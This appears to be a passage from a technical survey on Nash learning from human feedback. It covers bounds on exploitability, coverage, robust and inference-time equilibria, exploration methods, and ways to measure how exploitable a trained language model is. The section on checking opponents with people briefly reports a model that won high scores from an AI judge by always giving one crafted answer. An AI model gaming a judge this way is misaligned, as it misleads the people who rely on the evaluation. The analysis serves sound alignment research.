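An early way to use such data was to distrust any estimate that they don't support. Its logic is easiest to see without the KL penalty. Let P_low be a lower estimate, with P_low(y ≻ y') ≤ P(y ≻ y') for all pairs, and let π̂ be the policy with the best worst-case win rate under P_low. For any opponent π',

P(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ P_low(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ min over π'' of P_low(π* ≻ π'').

The first step holds because P_low is a lower bound on P, and the second because π̂ is at least as good as the equilibrium π* by this measure. Since π* wins at least half the time under P, the last quantity is at least 1/2 minus the largest average gap between P and P_low on pairs of an equilibrium response and a deviation. Errors on other pairs don't affect this bound, so unilateral coverage is enough.

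Pessimism stops the solver from choosing an overrated response that annotators rarely saw, but it cannot protect against an opponent who uses one. If nobody has compared such a response z with the equilibrium responses, the lower estimate against z is zero, and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the regularized game in two ways. The first algorithm fits one model and subtracts a bonus from its estimate for each pair. The bonus is large when another candidate model could give a different estimate for that pair but similar estimates on the data. The second algorithm keeps every model that fits the data about as well as the best one, and evaluates each pair of policies under the least favorable of these models. The bonus may be easier to approximate in practice, but the set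 of models gives a sharper bound and needs no uncertainty estimate for individual pairs.

For both algorithms, the duality gap is at most of order √(C/n) after n comparisons, where the coefficient C measures the data's coverage of pairs that include an equilibrium response. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data. If the data cover the worst deviation poorly, the bound can use the coefficient for a better-covered policy instead and add the difference in value between the two policies.

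The payoff in this game is the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)) rather than the win rate, and Ye and colleagues assume it is bounded. The bound contains a factor that grows with the assumed range of probabilities, from 21 if they lie between 0.1 and 0.9 to 201 if they lie between 0.01 and 0.99. Other things equal, the wider range needs about 90 times as many comparisons.

The equilibrium changes too. In the three-response game without a penalty, the log-odds equilibrium is (0.380, 0.240, 0.380), and response a beats it 51.8% of the time, which is 0.018 above one half. A developer who wants a guarantee on win rates would have to add this 0.018 even with perfect data.

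### A faster rate without pessimism

Zhang and colleagues show that the KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary. Their method fits P̂ by least squares and solves the regularized game as if P̂ were the true preferences. The proof uses a stability lemma, by which the learned equilibrium is close to the true one if P̂ is accurate on pairs that include a response from the true equilibrium.

For the symmetric preference game, the lemma takes a few lines. Let π̂ be the regularized equilibrium under P̂ and π_β the one under P. Both satisfy the equilibrium formula, each with its own preferences. Take the logarithm of both formulas, subtract one from the other, multiply by π̂(y) − π_β(y) and sum over responses:

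β[KL(π̂‖π_β) + KL(π_β‖π̂)] = Σ (π̂(y) − π_β(y)) [P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π_β)].

Now split the last bracket into two parts:

[P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P̂(y ≻ π_β)] + [P̂(y ≻ π_β) − P(y ≻ π_β)].

The first part contributes the double sum

Σ Σ (π̂(y) − π_β(y)) (π̂(y') − π_β(y')) P̂(y ≻ y').

Swapping y and y' leaves the sum unchanged but turns P̂ into 1 − P̂. The differences between the two policies add up to zero, so the constant 1 has no effect. The sum therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. This skew-symmetry cancellation removes the errors of P̂ on pairs in which both responses come from the learned policy. The data may not cover these pairs at all.

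What remains is the error against π_β. Call its largest absolute value u, the maximum over y of |P̂(y ≻ π_β) − P(y ≻ π_β)|. The right side is then at most 2u TV(π̂, π_β), and by Pinsker's inequality the left side is at least 4β TV(π̂, π_β)². Therefore

TV(π̂, π_β) ≤ u/(2β).

This form of the cancellation requires the preference model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair to add up to one. A developer can ensure this by averaging the model's answers over both orders. Zhang and colleagues write the argument for both players' policies together, and in that form it holds in any zero-sum game.

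The same two inequalities show that KL(π̂‖π_β) is at most u²/(2β²). The earlier bound on regularized exploitability then gives

ε_β(π̂) ≤ (β + 1/(4β)) u²/(2β²).

The error of P̂ enters as a square, because near an equilibrium a small change of policy has only a second-order effect on the regularized exploitability. The mean squared error of a least-squares fit shrinks like 1/n if the candidate models include P, and C_uni limits how much larger u² can be. Theorem 4 of the paper combines these facts: with high probability, the duality gap of the regularized game is at most of order

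(1/β + 1/β³) C_uni ln(M)/n,

where M is the number of candidate models. A hundred times as many comparisons now reduce the bound a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for the pessimistic methods.

Squaring the error tightens the bound only when P̂ is accurate. With β = 0.1, the bound above is 130u², which is less than u only for u below about 0.008. The table again uses the error in the probability that a beats c. The linear bound comes from the simple transfer, with the errors averaged over the learned policy.

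| Error of P̂ on a against c | Regularized exploitability | Linear bound | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.103 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0078 | 0.0075 |
| 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.0008 | 0.00007 |

A smaller penalty also requires more comparisons. Because of the factor 1/β³, halving β takes about eight times as many comparisons for the same bound. For a guarantee in the original game, the worst-case bound on the penalty's bias requires β to shrink in proportion to the target error ε, so the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε⁴. The fast rate can therefore require more comparisons in the original game than a linear bound, for which the number grows like 1/ε².

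### Add the error of the solver

Theorem 4 assumes an exact equilibrium of P̂. Theorem 8 replaces it with the last iterate of T rounds of self-play, which starts from the reference policy and uses the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − η_t β) π_ref(y)^(η_t β) exp(η_t P̂(y ≻ π_t)), with η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)).

With high probability, the duality gap is then at most of order

1/(β√T) + (1/β + 1/β³) C_uni ln(M)/n.

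The two errors add up. The proof shows that the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy stays within 2/β after every update. Within this range the penalty changes at a bounded rate, so the duality gap changes by at most three times the distance that the two policies move, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability. The KL divergence from the equilibrium of P̂ shrinks like 1/T, so by Pinsker's inequality the distance is of order 1/√T.

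Self-play can reduce only the first term, so a developer should stop training once that term is well below the second. More comparisons can reduce the second term but not the first.

The constants make the optimization term look worse than it is. With β = 0.1, the proof bounds this term by 24/(β√(T + 1)), so it takes 144 million rounds to guarantee a duality gap of 0.02. The count is this high because the step size shrinks. With a constant step of 0.38 and the contraction factor of 1 − ηβ cited earlier, fewer than 200 exact updates are enough in the three-response game. Neither count includes the additional regression error in each update.

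### Solving the game when the prompt arrives

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and compute an equilibrium separately for each prompt. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) propose a method for this, Best-of-Nash, in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. It draws N responses from the reference policy, compares every pair using P̂, solves the resulting game by linear programming, and samples the answer from the equilibrium.

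Their bound uses the root-mean-square error of P̂ on pairs drawn from the reference policy. They write it as ε(x) for a prompt x, but it isn't an exploitability, so call it δ_ref. The bound also uses what they call universal coverage:

C_all = max over all policies π of the average of π(y)/π_ref(y), with y drawn from π.

The policy that always gives the reference policy's rarest response attains the maximum, so C_all is one divided by the probability of that response. C_all is therefore at least the number of possible responses. The coefficients in this paper and the one by Zhang and colleagues are both called C_uni, but they are different quantities. Unilateral coverage concerns pairs with an equilibrium response and depends on the data and on how the candidate models generalize, while universal coverage has to account for every policy and depends only on the reference policy.

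Theorem 1 states that the duality gap under the true preferences is at most

3 δ_ref C_all, provided that N ≥ 4 ln(2/δ_ref) C_all.

The proof has three steps:

1. Under P̂, no mixture of the sampled responses beats the computed equilibrium more than half the time.
2. Replacing P̂ by P changes the win rate of such a mixture by at most δ_ref C_all. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which contributes a factor of √C_all for each of the two policies.
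3. The strongest opponent may use a response outside the sample. With enough samples this is so unlikely that it adds at most half as much again to the duality gap.

If the linear program returns only an ε_LP-equilibrium of the sampled game, the duality gap can grow by another 2ε_LP. Exploitability is then at most 1.5 δ_ref C_all + ε_LP. Hosseini and colleagues also analyze optimistic self-play as a faster substitute for the linear program and obtain a bound of 5 δ_ref C_all for its average iterate.

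Up to a constant, no method that only sees P̂ can do better. The proof again compares two worlds. Let the reference policy be uniform over K responses, and suppose that under P̂ the first response beats all others by m, while the others tie with each other. In the first world, the first response actually beats the second by 3m. In the second world, the second response beats the first by m. P̂ is off by 2m on this one pair in both worlds, so δ_ref is the same. A policy that gives the first response with probability p has a duality gap of at least 2(1 − p)m in the first world and 2pm in the second, so the larger gap is at least m. In terms of the average error, m = δ_ref K/(2√2), and K = C_all for a uniform reference policy.

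The average error is such a weak guide because all of it can fall on the one pair that decides the game. The guarantee here is weaker for learned preferences than for learned rewards. Hosseini and colleagues point out that for a reward model, the best achievable error grows only with the square root of coverage, and that only the coverage of the comparison policy matters.

In the three-response game with the 0.2 error, δ_ref is 0.094 and C_all is 3, so the bound on the duality gap is 0.85, while the actual gap is 0.18. With 1,000 equally likely responses, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible duality gap, unless δ_ref is below 0.0003. The condition on N is also demanding, since it requires enough samples to include practically every possible response. Even with an error of 0.1, the N of 64 used in the main experiments satisfies the condition only if there are at most five possible responses.

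The experiments therefore test the method, not the theorem. On 100 prompts each from three datasets, Best-of-Nash raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5%, from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%. Choosing the response with the best average win rate among the 64 did almost as well, at 72.5%, 67.9% and 45.7%. The likely reason is that in 73.8% of the samples Hosseini and colleagues checked, this response also beat every other response according to P̂, so it was the equilibrium, and mixing could make a difference only in the remaining quarter.

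### Optimize against a set of plausible preferences

If the data are compatible with several preference functions, a developer can look for a policy that does well under all of them. Suppose b beats a 51% of the time under P̂, but the data allow anything from 46% to 56%. If the policy always answers b, a could beat it 54% of the time. A policy that answers b 60% of the time and a otherwise loses at most 52.4% of the time anywhere in that range. If P̂ is right, this hedge does little harm, because the strongest opponent beats the policy only 50.4% of the time.

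*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any finite set of responses. Its set of plausible preferences contains every P whose KL divergence from P̂, summed over all pairs of responses, is at most a radius r (ρ in the paper). In the example with two responses, r is 0.005. The policy maximizes its payoff against the worst combination of opponent and preferences. If the true preferences lie in the set and we ignore the KL penalty toward the reference policy, the policy's win rate against every opponent is at least the optimal value of this worst-case problem.

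The developer has to choose the radius on which the guarantee depends. The radius limits the total divergence across all pairs, so it has to grow with the number of pairs. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and with 100 comparisons of each, sampling noise alone typically produces a total divergence of about 0.14. But training for too large a radius can weaken the policy's worst case at smaller radii. In tests on 60 small games with a cycle and one very narrow margin, the policy trained for a radius of 0.2 had a better worst case at that radius than the ordinary equilibrium in every game. At a radius of 0.05, its worst case was worse than the ordinary equilibrium's on average.

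Solving the worst-case problem exactly is hard, because the opponent and the preferences have to be chosen together, and such problems are NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues solve a substitute with four players: the policy, its opponent, an adversary who picks the preferences, and a multiplier γ that charges the adversary for moving away from P̂. The value of the substitute never exceeds the true worst-case value, apart from a small error δ for keeping all probabilities between δ and 1 − δ. Theorem 3 proves that after T rounds of optimistic updates, the average policy is within

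O(1/√T) + r γ_min

of the best worst-case value, where γ_min is the smallest multiplier allowed.

The second term is an error floor, and it can be large. The convergence proof needs γ_min ≥ 1/(4β), so the floor is at least r/(4β). In the 60 small games, β was 0.05, so a radius of 0.2 gives a floor of at least 1, which is vacuous for a win rate. The floor disappears if the best multiplier is also assumed to always lie in the allowed range. The number of rounds can also contain a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 485 million for β = 0.05. Ahmed and colleagues state that their experiments do not verify the guarantees, and for the small games they used a different procedure that solves the inner problem exactly. At a radius of 0.2, that procedure closed 96% of the gap between the ordinary equilibrium and the best worst-case value.

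### Collect the missing comparisons

Hedging cannot make up for missing data. In the two-world example with a and b, the most cautious policy gives both answers equally often and can still lose 60% of the time. Comparing a with b 21 times would identify the better answer with 97% probability.

Many training methods do collect new comparisons as they go, but they compare responses that the current policy already tends to give. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that this can fail badly for INPO, the self-play method with a KL penalty. There is a game in which, with probability at least 1 − q, the duality gap stays above a fixed constant for all T rounds if the batch size n satisfies

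4n(T + 1) ≤ q e^(1/(4β)).

This is not a problem for β = 0.1, but for β = 0.01 and q = 0.05, even 900 million samples are too few. With a smaller penalty, responses that are rarer under the reference policy can still matter at the equilibrium, and a policy does not learn about responses it never samples.

ENPO, the method proposed in the paper, extends INPO by rewarding the new policy for keeping the previous policy's responses likely, which stabilizes the update. It also trains an explorer, a separate policy that supplies one response in each new pair. The explorer looks for responses on which the current policy could still differ most from some alternative policy, relative to how tightly the existing pairs limit that difference. This ratio is much like the one that defines coverage, and the next batch of comparisons reduces the high values the explorer finds.

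Theorem 3.3 bounds the regret after T rounds by a term of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with no exponential dependence on 1/β. The average error per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The set of policies is finite and contains the reference policy and the regularized equilibrium.
- It also contains the exact update of each policy, except for policies already very close to the equilibrium.
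- The log-ratio between any two of its policies is at most a constant divided by β.

The bound also contains a coefficient that reflects how hard the game is to explore. Even if this coefficient stays bounded, the guarantee requires many comparisons. Round t uses on the order of t³ comparisons, so T rounds use about T⁴/4. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds and 256 times as many comparisons. The paper does not optimize the batch size.

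A second algorithm, BENPO, reduces the sum of the duality gaps over T rounds to order ln(T)/β, so the average gap shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. But it needs an explicit set of candidate preference functions that includes the true one, and a procedure that solves each estimated game exactly. Ye and colleagues had avoided the exponential dependence under similar requirements, but at the slower rate of 1/√T.

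DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the explorer's optimization problem with a simpler approximation that the theorem does not cover. After three iterations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its best setting won 58.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 53.7% for INPO's best setting. The difference was much larger at the biggest step size, where INPO won only 30.2%, less than the untrained model's 34.8%. The feedback in these runs came from a reward model, so the preferences had no cycles. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of exploration and stabilization only in that easier case.

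## Estimate the exploitability of a trained language model

The bounds so far depend on quantities that developers can rarely check, such as the error of every update or the coverage of the data. But a developer can freeze the trained policy and measure how often an opponent beats it.

This test is exact in a small game because a developer can calculate the win rate of every possible answer. Liu and colleagues tracked their methods this way in the three-response game, where COMAL's gap fell below 10⁻⁹. Exact calculation also works for small games with several moves and hidden cards. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) finds the best response in such games by linear programming.

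For a language model, the maximum runs over all policies, and even those that always give the same answer to a given prompt are too many to list. With 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers to each prompt, so the developer has to search for a strong opponent without knowing whether a stronger one exists.

### What an opponent can prove

Exploitability is a maximum over opponents, so if any opponent beats the model with probability 1/2 + g, the model's exploitability is at least g, no matter how the developer found that opponent.

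The measured win rate contains sampling error. If the n prompts are independent and the opponent was chosen in advance, a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to get a 95% lower confidence bound on the true win rate by subtracting √(ln 20/(2n)) from the measured rate. The deduction is 12 percentage points for 100 prompts, 4.3 points for 805 and 1.2 points for 10,000. If an opponent wins 60% of comparisons on 100 prompts, the lower bound is 48%, which is too low to show at this confidence level that the opponent wins more than half the time.

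Failing to find a winning opponent does not show that a policy is hard to exploit. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained an opponent against their own version of the game-playing program AlphaZero. In chess, the opponent learned to beat an early checkpoint but not later ones. Stronger opponents did exist, since the finished program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

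Exploitability can be given an upper limit when there are very few actions. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests language models in matching pennies, a game with two choices in which a predictable player loses. Opponents fitted to the models' choices gained between 16% and 56% over their equilibrium payoff. When the models had access to a randomizer, the gains fell to between −1.5% and 14%. The −1.5% was against Claude Haiku 5.5, but the data still allowed a gain of up to 14.3% for an opponent who knew the model's exact probabilities. Without that upper limit, the −1.5% could have been mistaken for evidence of equilibrium play.

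### Opponents in order of strength and cost

Earlier checkpoints of the same run take the least compute to obtain as opponents, and they are most useful when training cycles between policies. In the three-response game, iterative DPO can jump from always answering c to always answering a, and then to always answering b. The checkpoint from two rounds earlier then beats the current one 90% of the time. If training steadily improves the policy, the earlier checkpoints lose to it and don't help estimate its exploitability.

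Policies trained by rival methods take more compute to produce, but a comparison of methods produces them anyway. Even a strong rival can fail to reveal how exploitable a policy is. In the three-response game, the equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against every policy, including the one that always answers c, whose exploitability is 0.3. Timbers and colleagues saw a milder case in a small poker game, where a policy very close to equilibrium won only 30% of what was possible against a weak opponent.

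A developer can build a stronger opponent from existing rivals by choosing among them separately for each prompt. Suppose two rivals each win 50% of comparisons overall, but one wins 60% on the first half of the prompts and 40% on the second, and the other does the reverse. An opponent that uses the better rival on each prompt wins 60% of the time. Choosing the rival and evaluating the resulting opponent require different samples. *Do Language Models Mix?* uses half of the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's action and the other half to score it.

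Best-of-N selection builds an opponent for the policy under test. For each prompt, the developer draws N candidate answers, compares each with several of the policy's answers, and uses the one that wins most often as the opponent. Reusing the same comparisons to measure the win rate would inflate it. If 64 candidates each have a true win rate of 50% against the policy and each is compared ten times, the apparent best one wins about 85% of its comparisons. With 25 comparisons per candidate, the selection alone takes 1,600 judgments per prompt, or about 1.3 million for 805 prompts.

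The source of the candidates limits what the search can find. If the policy always answers c, sampling candidates from it returns only c, which ties, while sampling from a uniform reference policy soon finds a, which beats c 80% of the time. For text, a developer can pool answers from the reference policy, rival models and high-temperature sampling, but the search will still miss answers that are rare in all of these.

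### Train a best response

The opponent that requires the most compute is a second model trained only to beat π. Freezing π turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward for a response y is P̂(y ≻ π). This reward doesn't change during training, so the cycles of self-play cannot occur.

Timbers and colleagues tested this approach in two small games with a known answer, where their trained opponents reached between 86% and 99.6% of the exact value. In a version of Texas Hold'em poker with a few fixed bet sizes, they compared the method with local best response, which values each action by assuming that both players only check from that point on.

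| Policy under test | Exploitability found by training | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 65% |

Each search missed about a third of the exploitability in one of the two cases. A developer should therefore run several kinds of search and keep the strongest opponent. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) builds three opponents by different methods, and *NashDreamer* (2026) takes the best of ten training runs. Picking the best run also favors runs that scored well by chance, so the developer should measure the final win rate on new prompts.

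*NashDreamer* also includes a simple check that can show when training has failed to find a best response. An opponent that copies the policy does as well as the policy does against itself, so a trained opponent that does worse is not a best response. In a preference game, this means a win rate below one half. Starting the opponent from the policy's own weights gives it a win rate of one half before training. This may also avoid the problem that Timbers and colleagues suspect in chess, where a randomly initialized opponent never won and so had nothing to learn from.

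A policy that does well against other trained policies has little protection against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. In a two-player game in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such opponents succeeded at least 90% of the time on average, even against policies from league training, which uses a growing pool of opponents. Trained opponents can still track progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains one against each of several checkpoints of a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponent's average reward per round fell from about 1.0 against an early checkpoint to about 0.25 against later ones. The program therefore became harder to exploit by this kind of search, but its true exploitability may have fallen by less than the reward did.

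For language models, the closest published method is the explorer in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, but it is designed to collect better comparisons during training, not to measure the final policy. Measuring exploitability would take substantial but not prohibitive compute. Liu and colleagues needed about 100 hours on eight GPUs for each of their longer training runs, and the search budget in *NashDreamer* was a tenth of the training steps of the largest checkpoint it evaluated.

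### Check the opponent with people

An opponent trained with P̂ may exploit the preference model rather than the policy. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a model scored highly with an AI judge by always giving the same specially crafted answer. Similarly, in Go, an opponent built by Timbers and colleagues reliably beat a strong program by steering toward final positions that the computer's scoring rules counted as wins, although human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to the program.

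Human raters can check whether the opponent beats the policy at a moderate cost, because only one pair of policies is left to compare. With 10,000 human comparisons on different prompts, the allowance for sampling error is 1.2 percentage points. If the opponent's win rate is still above 50% after subtracting this allowance, the policy is exploitable under the true preferences, however inaccurate P̂ is elsewhere.

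### A formula for the regularized game

With a KL penalty, no search is necessary, because the best response ν has the known form given earlier. The part of the payoff that it controls is β ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(P(y ≻ π)/β) over responses from the reference policy. Adding the penalty that π pays and subtracting one half gives

ε_β(π) = β ln E_ref[exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)] + β KL(π‖π_ref) − 1/2.

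A developer can estimate every term from samples:

1. Draw responses from the reference policy and estimate how often each beats π.
2. Average the exponentials of these win rates divided by β, take the logarithm and multiply by β.
3. Draw responses from π and average ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to estimate the KL divergence.
4. Combine the terms for each prompt, and only then average over prompts.

For the uniform policy in the three-response game with β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0037, the same value as before.

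The estimate becomes unreliable as β shrinks. Win rates lie between zero and one, so the exponential ranges from 1 to e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the largest possible value is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times the smallest. With β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁴³, and a single very rare response can determine the average.

Suppose that π equals the reference policy and that one response, with a probability of one in a million, always beats every other response, while all the others tie with each other. This response adds 0.000015 to the regularized exploitability when β = 0.1, and 0.36 when β = 0.01. A sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the estimate is zero. In the Llama runs of Liu and colleagues, β was about 0.0007 in the first stage, so the factor e^(1/β) was more than e¹⁴⁰⁰.

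Noise in the win rates raises the estimate, because the exponential magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. Suppose every response ties with π, and the developer estimates each win rate from 25 yes-or-no comparisons. With β = 0.1 and many responses, the formula then returns 0.05 instead of zero. Reducing this bias to 0.001 takes about 1,250 comparisons per response. Since missing responses lower the estimate and noise raises it, the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

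An explicit opponent still gives a valid lower bound. The KL divergence of best-of-N selection from the policy that supplies the candidates is at most ln N − 1 + 1/N, which is 3.17 nats for N = 64. If the candidates come from the reference policy, then

ε_β(π) ≥ (win rate of best-of-N against π) − 1/2 − β(ln N − 1 + 1/N) + β KL(π‖π_ref).

For N = 64, the deduction for the opponent's KL divergence is 0.32 with β = 0.1 but only 0.03 with β = 0.01. The explicit opponent therefore works best when β is small, which is also when the sampling formula is least reliable.

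Zhou et al. and Tiapkin et al. calculate the error in the regularized game for small synthetic problems but report only win rates for language models.

### Win rates of trained language models

Four groups compared their methods with rivals or with fixed answers, always using AI judges. The table gives lower bounds on exploitability, calculated from the published win rates. Each bound is the highest win rate of any reported opponent against that policy, minus one half, with no deduction for sampling error. "None" means no reported opponent won more than half the time.

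| Experiment | Starting model | Other methods | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | Nash-MD-PG 0.24, Online IPO 2 0.16, Online IPO 1 0.08, Nash-MD 0.05, MPO 0.03 | EGPO: none |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 0.44 | INPO-L 0.39, IPO 0.29, DPO 0.29, INPO 0.14, Iter-IPO-L 0.13, Iter-IPO 0.10 | COMAL: none |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 | DPO 0.30, IPO 0.29, INPO 0.08, Iter-IPO 0.07 | COMAL: none |
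| Tiapkin and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 0.44 | Online IPO 0.06, Online DPO 0.03 | Nash Prox: none |
| Hosseini and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 0.26 | Best average win rate 0.04 | Optimistic self-play 0.03, Best-of-Nash 0.01 |

The positive numbers are evidence that a policy is not an equilibrium under the judge's preferences. "None" is much weaker evidence that a policy is an equilibrium. In the three-response game, a policy that always answers *b* wins 90% of comparisons against one that always answers *a*. If a table contained only these two policies, the one that answers *b* would be listed as "none", although its exploitability is 0.4.

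**EGPO.** Zhou and colleagues used one Gemma-2-2B model as the policy and another, fine-tuned on preference data, as both the source of feedback and the judge. They trained a policy with each method for ten epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts. For each method, they selected the two checkpoints that did best against the reference policy, then compared these checkpoints across methods. The table above uses the later checkpoint. EGPO, a self-play method that uses a one-step lookahead before each update, won 77.4% of comparisons with the reference policy and between 52.1% and 74.2% with the other methods.

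This is good evidence that EGPO made more progress than the other methods in the same number of epochs. But EGPO is designed to find the equilibrium of the regularized game, and these win rates leave out the KL penalty. A policy can get a high win rate by moving further from the reference policy than the regularized equilibrium does, so the results don't show that EGPO got closer to that equilibrium.

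The same experiment shows why win rate against a fixed opponent is a poor measure. Against the reference policy, MPO's two checkpoints scored 70.2% and 71.9%, compared with 72.8% and 72.9% for Nash-MD, the original method of Munos and colleagues. Yet MPO won all four head-to-head comparisons, with win rates between 50.8% and 53.6%. Zhou and colleagues call this non-transitive behavior, but it is not a cycle, since both methods beat the reference policy.

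A Bradley–Terry reward can produce the same reversal. Suppose the reference policy's answers always score 0, a first model's always score 1, and a second model's score 2 three times out of four and −2 otherwise. Against the reference policy, the first model wins 73% of the time and the second 69%, but the second beats the first 56% of the time.

**COMAL.** Liu and colleagues trained and judged their models with the same mixture of two reward models, and tested them on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COMAL beat its closest rival, iterative IPO, 60.2% of the time. After the deduction for sampling error on 805 prompts, iterative IPO's exploitability under this judge is at least 0.059. With Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate was 56.9% and the lower bound is 0.026.

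The comparison in the Llama experiment favored the other methods in one respect, because Liu and colleagues used the best checkpoints of iterative IPO and INPO, which deteriorated later in training, but used COMAL's final policy. The versions with a stronger penalty, marked L in the table, remained stable for all 18 rounds. INPO-L nevertheless lost 89% of comparisons with iterative IPO, so its exploitability is at least 0.39. This could come from the penalty, unfinished training or both, and we cannot tell which from a win rate.

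COMAL's average win rate was still rising late in training, which suggests that the policy had not yet converged. An evaluation that used only the starting Llama model as a fixed opponent would have ranked COMAL last of the five methods, because its win rate against that model was 90.4%, while DPO, IPO, INPO and iterative IPO scored between 92.4% and 94.2%.

COMAL's exploitability also has a positive lower bound under a different judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with fixed answers from GPT-4, the Llama version scored 41.3%. The fixed answers therefore won about 58.7% of the time, so the model's exploitability on those prompts is at least about 0.09 under GPT-4's preferences.

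Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with Nash Prox, using a 2-billion-parameter judge, and tested it with a separate judge, Gemma3-27B-IT. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with Online DPO and 56.3% with Online IPO, with 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 percentage points. Even at the lower ends of these intervals, exploitability is at least 0.017 for Online DPO and 0.046 for Online IPO.

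The separate judge makes it less likely that Nash Prox won by exploiting quirks of the training judge. It also means the lower bounds combine errors from the solver and the preference model. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours, so two plausible opponents are missing.

**Best-of-Nash.** Hosseini and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted disagreements as draws. Since the opponent is a fixed set of reference answers, Best-of-Nash's score gives a positive lower bound on its exploitability only if it is below 50%. Best-of-Nash scored well above 50% on TLDR and HelpSteer2. On the third dataset, UltraFeedback, the reference answers won 51.2% of the time, but with 100 prompts, a 1.2-point advantage is far too small to establish a positive lower bound.

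Another test on HelpSteer2 used a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Fine-tuning with Nash-MD raised its score against the reference answers from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% without changing the weights. The reference answers therefore beat the fine-tuned model 58.5% of the time, but 100 prompts would again be too few to show with Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence, that they win more than half the time.

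On TLDR, Best-of-Nash's score rose steadily as the number of samples grew from 1 to 64. A rising score against fixed answers doesn't establish a better approximation of the equilibrium, which is how Hosseini and colleagues interpret the result. In the three-response game, for example, moving from the equilibrium to always answering b raises the win rate against a from 50% to 90%, but also raises the exploitability from zero to 0.4.

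## Add up the errors and check whether the bound says anything

Training with a KL penalty and a preference model P̂ involves three errors at once: the solver stops early, the penalty shifts the equilibrium, and P̂ differs from the true preferences P. The graded guarantee for the regularized game and the transfer from P̂ to P combine into one inequality. For every opponent π',

P(π' ≻ π) − 1/2 ≤ ε̂_β(π) + β [KL(π'‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)] + Δ(π', π).

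Here ε̂_β(π) is the regularized exploitability under P̂, and Δ(π', π) is the average of P(y ≻ y') − P̂(y ≻ y') over responses y from π' and y' from π. Since the strongest opponent can always give a single response, the exploitability under the true preferences satisfies

ε(π) ≤ ε̂_β(π) + β [max over y of ln(1/π_ref(y)) − KL(π‖π_ref)] + max over y of Δ(y, π).

### The total for three responses

This example uses the three-response game with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1. In P̂, the probability that a beats c is 0.78 instead of 0.8, and training stops at the policy (0.33, 0.31, 0.36). The table shows the three terms and what is needed to halve each one while the others stay the same.

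| Term | Value | What halving it takes | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver error | 0.002 | About 18 more exact updates | 0.118 |
| KL penalty | 0.110 | β = 0.05, with four times as many updates for the same solver error | 0.064 |
| Preference-model error | 0.007 | About 1,600 comparisons of a with c instead of 400 | 0.115 |

The total is 0.119, so no opponent wins more than 61.9% of the time. The strongest opponent always answers c and actually wins 52.5%. More than 90% of the total comes from the KL penalty, so more training or more comparisons would hardly tighten the bound.

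The bound through the distance from the regularized equilibrium gives a different picture. Write π̂_β for the exact regularized equilibrium under P̂ and ε̂(π̂_β) for its exploitability in the unregularized game under P̂. Then

ε(π) ≤ ε̂(π̂_β) + √(ε̂_β(π)/(2β)) + max over y of Δ(y, π).

The terms are 0.015, 0.097 and 0.007, which also add up to 0.119, but the solver's error is now the largest. About 200 more exact updates would reduce the total to about 0.025. A developer should therefore calculate both bounds before deciding what to improve. However, the distance bound requires the exploitability of the exact regularized equilibrium, which is easy to calculate for three responses but infeasible for text.

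### The number of updates for a language model

Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO, their self-play method with a one-step lookahead, reaches any target duality gap in the original game. For a gap of 0.1, which is an exploitability of 0.05, their theorem sets β to 0.1/(4 ln|Y|) and requires a step size below 1/(2|Y|), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, |Y| is about 10⁴⁵⁰ and ln|Y| is about 1,037 nats, so β is about 0.000024. With these values, their proof guarantees that gap only after more than 10⁴⁵⁸ updates.

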